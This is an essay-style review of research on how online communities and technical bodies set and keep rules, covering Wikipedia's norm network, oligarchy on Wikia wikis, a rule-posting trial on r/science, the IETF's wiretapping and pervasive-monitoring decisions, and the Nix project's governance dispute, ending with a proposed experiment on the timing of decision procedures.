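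### Fifteen years of Wikipedia's norms

The best evidence that early rules last comes from Wikipedia, whose editors write down their norms on public pages and link them to one another. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2015) mapped these pages for the English-language site. They started from "Assume good faith", followed its links to other pages about how to edit and behave, and continued from there. After removing lists, noticeboards and similar pages, they had 1,976 pages with 17,235 links between them. Only 169 of the pages were official policies or guidelines. Most of the rest were essays, in which editors give advice or interpret the rules.

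The study measured a page's importance by how often a reader who clicked on links at random would arrive at it. A page scores highly on this measure, called eigenvector centrality, if many other pages link to it, particularly pages that are important themselves. High-scoring pages also had more editors and more views, so the measure partly reflects what people pay attention to.

Wikipedia's editors wrote most of its policies before most of their colleagues arrived. More than half of the policy and guideline pages existed by May 2005, when Wikipedia had less than a fifth of its peak number of active editors. By the peak, in March 2007, more than 80% of the policy and guideline pages existed, compared with less than a third of the essays and other pages. The 20 most important pages in 2015 all dated from 2006 or earlier, and 11 of them dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3%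 of its peak number of editors. The most important page, which tells editors to write from a neutral point of view, dates from December 2001.

The ranking of pages by importance also changed little. A page's importance in 2001 correlated with its importance in 2015 at 0.87, though this figure covers only pages that existed in 2001. Later editors mostly wrote commentary on the early rules and did not replace them.

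But Heaberlin and DeDeo found many old pages that never became important and were as obscure in 2015 as the newest ones. After they accounted for a page's length, its number of editors and how much those editors had discussed it, its age no longer helped to predict its importance. Founders can therefore expect some, but not all, of their early rules to last.

Early pages also had an advantage unrelated to their quality. The number of links to a typical page grew by about 12.7% a year. If an older page has 20 links and a newer one has 10, and both grow at that rate, they will have about 66 and 33 after ten years, so the older page's lead will have grown from 10 links to 33. Small early leads grew in a similar way in the experiments on songs and party positions.

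The study has other limits as a test of whether norms last. It measures links between pages, so a page could keep its place while editors rewrote its text or stopped obeying it. The core pages also grew further apart in the network over time, as each gathered its own group of related pages. Few essays dealt with conflicts between core norms, though in a serious dispute each side can probably appeal to a different norm. Heaberlin and DeDeo give the example of an essay about people who push a biased point of view politely, following the norm of civility in order to break the norm of neutrality.

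### Who gains power as wikis grow

Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest several reasons why the norms stayed stable. The first editors may have chosen well, or people who disliked the norms may not have joined. The norms may also have suited the people who wrote them. If early editors were mostly students with free time, for example, they might have expected everyone to answer criticism quickly, which would later put people with full-time jobs at a disadvantage in arguments.

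Shaw and Hill tested a broader version of that worry in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014). In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which says that a few early members take control of any organisation as it grows and then run it in their own interests. Shaw and Hill looked for this pattern in 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia, using complete records of edits from 2004 to April 2010.

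They found three signs of it as wikis gained contributors:

- Wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of contributors (about 2.7 times as many people, if they used natural logarithms) reduced the odds by 19%.
- The existing administrators did more of the administrative work.
- Administrators undid more of the edits that experienced members made.

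The direction of these results is more believable than the size of the last two. Shaw and Hill estimate that 1% more accounts was associated with 5% more reversals of experienced members' edits. Taken literally, this estimate implies that doubling the number of accounts would multiply such reversals by about 30.

The results support the objection that early members keep control, although some of the wikis seemed much more democratic than others. Undoing an edit also isn't necessarily an abuse of power, since experienced people make mistakes too, and a large wiki may need stricter standards. Early members kept control even though many of these wikis had few formal rules, so leaving rules unwritten doesn't protect against founders' power. Someone worried about that power might do better to write an early rule that limits it, such as fixed terms for administrators.

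Members can sometimes remove their leaders without one. In a Reddit forum where people exchange goods by post, the moderators did little to stop scams, and the members voted in new moderators who immediately required photographs and safer payments. But on one of the wikis that Kiene and colleagues studied, the founder returned after six months away, decided that the rules had become too lax, and changed them without consulting the other administrators.

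### What happens when a forum displays its rules

Rules that last are useful only if they affect what people do. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes a randomised trial on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had about 13.5 million subscribers. About 1,200 volunteers enforced the forum's rules, and in the month before the trial they removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments.

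For 29 days in 2016, a program randomly chose which new discussions would display the forum's rules at the top. The moderators adjusted their software so that they couldn't see which ones did. The trial covered 2,190 discussions of scientific articles and 62,457 comments, 18,264 of them from first-time commenters. Where the rules were displayed, newcomers' comments were about 8 percentage points more likely to comply with them, and newcomers made about 70% more comments.

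Because of the second effect, better behaviour didn't reduce moderators' work. The table applies the average results to a group of discussions that would otherwise attract 100 comments from newcomers.

| Newcomers' comments | Rules not displayed | Rules displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 170 |
| Comply with the rules | 48 | 95 |
| Moderators remove | 52 | 75 |

The forum gains 47 acceptable comments, and the moderators have 23 more to remove. That would be worthwhile for many forums, but one with few moderators might struggle to keep up.

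In the first report of the trial, Matias (2016) also included 24 sessions in which scientists answered readers' questions. There, posting the rules reduced newcomers' comments by about 65%. That is a surprisingly large effect in the opposite direction, but the sample was small and Matias had not planned to look for it. The message posted in these sessions was longer, gave more instructions and told academics how to display their credentials, so some readers may have concluded that the forum was not for them. Posting rules won't always make newcomers feel welcome.

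Matias points out that the trial can't show whether the same people behaved better or different people decided to comment. For a community preparing for political conflict, a bigger limitation is that the forum already had rules and a large team to enforce them, and the program varied only whether people saw the rules. The trial is good evidence for displaying rules, but it did not test when a community should write them. Moderators also judged compliance by a standard they already agreed on. In a political dispute, members may disagree about whether the rule is fair or whether the moderators have any right to apply it, and showing them the rule again won't settle that.

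Experiments closer to political argument have been less encouraging. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen created six private Reddit forums and randomly assigned 520 Americans to them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. In two of the forums, the researchers reminded people to stay civil, respectful and on topic. Comments there were no less toxic than in the two control forums, and participation was no more equal.

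The reminders had little chance to help, because the participants mostly shared a political outlook and were polite in every forum. The researchers also did not punish rudeness, and they think enforcement might have changed the result. With only two forums of each kind, they could have missed a real effect. But *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven short messages on a much larger sample of 4,081 people, using an imitation social media site. The messages included reminders of what other people do or approve of. None of the seven significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts.

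A rule added late can help a little, at least for a while. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) traced the rules of 5,225 Reddit communities over more than five years, and used a language model to classify members' comments about how moderators ran their communities. On average, 11% of these comments were positive and 32% were negative. After a community added a rule, the positive share rose by 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77, but the improvement disappeared after about six months.

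Moderators often add a rule because something has just gone wrong. Members' opinions might have recovered anyway as they forgot the incident, so the rule may not have caused even this small improvement. The improvement also doesn't show that an early rule would have done better.

### The internet engineers and wiretapping

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that allow computers on different networks to communicate. Anyone can take part, and there is no formal membership. The IETF makes decisions by "rough consensus" instead of voting. Rough consensus means that most participants agree and the group has considered the remaining objections, even if it has not satisfied everyone who raised them. Under the IETF's 1998 guidelines for working groups, 51% agreement is not enough for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. The chair of each working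 group judges whether the group has reached rough consensus, and people who disagree can appeal through a process published in 1996.

The next year, people in an internet telephony working group asked whether to build in features for wiretapping. Many countries already required such features in ordinary telephone equipment. The IETF's leaders decided that one working group should not settle the question alone, and opened it to everybody. A *Wired* report, quoted in Sally Floyd's list of papers on the IETF's history, later described the process as "a grim debate, and thousands of mailing list messages".

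*IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (IETF, 2000) is the IETF's own account of its debate over wiretapping features. Nearly 500 people subscribed to a mailing list on the subject, and about a tenth of them posted to it. At a meeting in Washington, 29 people spoke. Their views ranged from denying that governments have any right to wiretap to arguing that wiretapping would happen anyway and that the internet's own engineers should design it. Many people had spoken against the features and few had spoken strongly for them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

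In May 2000 the IETF announced that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. Its reasons were mostly technical or about its role. It said that its standards have to work in countries with different laws, and that wiretapping features make a system more complicated and therefore less secure, even when nobody uses them.

The IETF explicitly declined to say whether wiretapping was wrong. Its participants disagreed, and a standard works the same way whatever its user's motives. Someone who thought police wiretaps were justified could therefore accept the decision without admitting a moral error. The policy also encouraged companies that built wiretapping features to publish how they worked, and in 2004 Cisco, a maker of network equipment, did so in the IETF's own document series. The decision kept wiretapping work out of the common standards, but it did not stop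 people from wiretapping the internet.

### The internet engineers and mass surveillance

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents about mass surveillance from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The policy of 2000 did not fully cover this surveillance. Its definition of wiretapping required someone to target a particular sender or recipient, and it explicitly excluded random monitoring of a large population, although searching the results for a smaller group would count. The engineers had thought carefully about this definition, but within 14 years their successors needed another decision.

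The organisation used the same procedure to reach it. On 20 November 2013, Farrell and Tschofenig posted a first draft, which optimistically opened by stating that the IETF "has consensus" that pervasive monitoring is a technical attack. In his blog post *Pervasive Monitoring is an Attack* (May 2014), Tim Bray called the route to this consensus "particularly rough" and the resistance "vociferous". The final version, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), no longer opens with the claim of consensus, but states that the document represents the IETF's consensus after public review.

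The resulting obligation was fairly modest. People who design a standard must be able to describe how they have considered pervasive monitoring and, where relevant, justify their choices. As in 2000, the engineers turned a dispute about governments into a question about design. By calling monitoring an attack in the technical sense, they avoided judging the people who do it.

The IETF's general procedure lasted through both disputes, while its specific policy on wiretapping needed a supplement. This fits the idea that founders can settle procedures more reliably than policies. But the procedure also gives a lot of power to whoever judges whether there is consensus, and people can still dispute whether it was applied properly. In 2025, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained that the chairs of one working group had declared consensus on an encryption proposal despite substantial objections.

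### The Nix project and its sponsors

Nix is a free system for installing and configuring software, and NixOS is a Linux operating system built on it. Eelco Dolstra created Nix in the early 2000s as part of his university research, and volunteers came to maintain it. By 2023 the project had a formal process for technical proposals, a team of moderators, and a foundation with a board. But it had no settled policy on sponsors, and members disagreed about who had the final say when these bodies clashed.

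In September 2023 the organisers of the Nix project's European conference accepted sponsorship from Anduril, an American maker of military drones and other weapons, and then dropped it after protests. Anduril also sponsored a Nix conference in California the following March. Opponents didn't want the project's name to help a weapons company recruit engineers. Others replied that anyone may use free software, and that rejecting a company for lawful work would bring politics into a technical project.

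The dispute then became about who ran the project. In an open letter of April 2024, critics called on Dolstra to resign from the foundation's board. They accused him of undermining people who were supposed to have authority, and of having a conflict of interest because he had co-founded Determinate Systems, which sells products based on Nix. Dolstra denied controlling the project and said he was only one member of the board. Both accounts could be true, since a founder with one vote may still have great influence, particularly if nobody has written down its limits.

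By the end of the month, the board had announced that Dolstra would leave it and that an assembly would design a new system of government. The assembly wrote a constitution, and that autumn contributors elected a steering committee. Some critics had already left to work on Lix, a separate version of Nix with its own leadership.

The constitution did not end the conflict. In September 2025 members of the moderation team resigned together, accusing the steering committee of interfering in their work. An elected committee can reasonably claim the right to oversee unelected moderators, though it is also reasonable for moderators to want protection from political interference. The project had gone from having no clear authority to having two bodies that disagreed about how to divide it. It held another committee election that autumn, so the constitution at least gave people a way to replace those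 they blamed.

The IETF may have coped partly because it had settled its rules in advance, and Nix may have suffered partly because it hadn't. People in the IETF argued about wiretapping without also having to argue about who was entitled to decide. In Nix, arguments about who was entitled to decide largely displaced arguments about the issues themselves.

But the cases differ in too many other ways to prove it. The IETF had no founder with a company built on its work. Its participants came from many competing firms and were used to losing technical arguments to one another. It also faced an easier question, because engineers who disagree about the police can still agree that a hidden access point makes a system less secure. Nix had no similar technical reason to take or refuse Anduril's money.

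Nix was about 20 years old when its dispute began, and the IETF was 13 when people first asked it about wiretapping, so a lack of time to agree on a procedure doesn't explain the difference.

### Why lasting rules are not necessarily good rules

Useful rules may last because people want to keep them, but rules can last for other reasons. People who dislike a rule may leave, leaving only its supporters to judge it. The people who benefit from it may control any attempt to change it. Changing it may be too much trouble once hundreds of other pages refer to it. A rule can also last indefinitely because nobody has ever needed it.

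Fediverse leaders told Kiene and colleagues that they copied the rules of mastodon.social, the best-known server, partly because administrators of other servers might block a new server that seemed badly run. Each copy made the rules look more standard, which gave the next leader more reason to copy them. The rules may be excellent, but their popularity is weak evidence of that, because leaders adopted them partly to reassure one another.

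The communities that researchers study are also a biased sample, because communities that have shut down leave few records and nobody to interview. Suppose that 1,000 communities start in the same year, and in the first week 900 copy a set of rules and 100 don't. Ten years later, 10% of each group survive. A researcher who studies only the survivors will find 90 communities with early rules and 10 without, and may conclude that early rules help communities survive, even though they made no difference.

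Nearly all the evidence on online communities has this problem to some degree. Wikipedia is the most successful wiki. Shaw and Hill chose some of the largest wikis on Wikia, Kiene and colleagues looked for active communities, and Leibmann and colleagues needed communities popular enough for an internet archive to save their rules at least every six months. The evidence from the two engineering communities has a different bias, since the IETF is well known for making decisions and Nix became known to outsiders largely because of its crisis.

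### How to test the effect of timing

The six forums that Oswald and colleagues created suggest a better method. Researchers could start many new forums and randomly assign people to them. Each forum would have the same number of members, the same subject and a sum of money to give to charity. Halfway through the study, the researchers would offer every forum twice as much to give away if it accepted a donation from a weapons company.

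All the forums would face this dispute. On the first day, a third would receive a short decision procedure covering who may vote, what majority is enough and how to appeal. Another third would receive the same procedure a few days after the argument had started, and the rest would never receive one. Each moderator would run one forum of each kind, to separate the effect of timing from the effect of leadership. The researchers could repeat the experiment with forums of 10 and 100 people to find out whether timing matters more in larger groups.

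Besides measuring politeness and whether people obeyed the procedure, the researchers should record whether each forum reached a decision, whether people on the losing side thought the process was fair, and how many of them were still taking part six months later. The last measure matters because a forum can look harmonious after half its members have left.

The experiment would need many forums, because members of a forum influence each other, so each forum counts as a single result. Suppose 50% of forums with a late procedure reach a decision, compared with 80% of those with an early one. Researchers would need about 39 forums of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. With three kinds of forum and 30 people per forum, that is about 3,500 people, nearly seven times as many as Oswald and colleagues recruited.

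Giving every forum the same procedure isolates the effect of timing, but members of a real community write their own rules, and those who do so during a dispute will each try to help their own side. The researchers could test this by asking a second set of forums to write their own procedures, some before the offer and some after it.

An experiment lasting a few weeks among strangers is also very different from a project people have worked on for twenty years. Researchers could combine the experiment with a study of real software projects, choosing every project of a certain size that started in a given year, including those that were later abandoned. They would record when each project's members first wrote down how they made decisions, then compare projects of similar size that faced similar disputes, some with the founder still in charge and some without. From this study alone, they couldn't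 rule out that sensible people both write rules early and handle disputes well, so they would still need the experiment.
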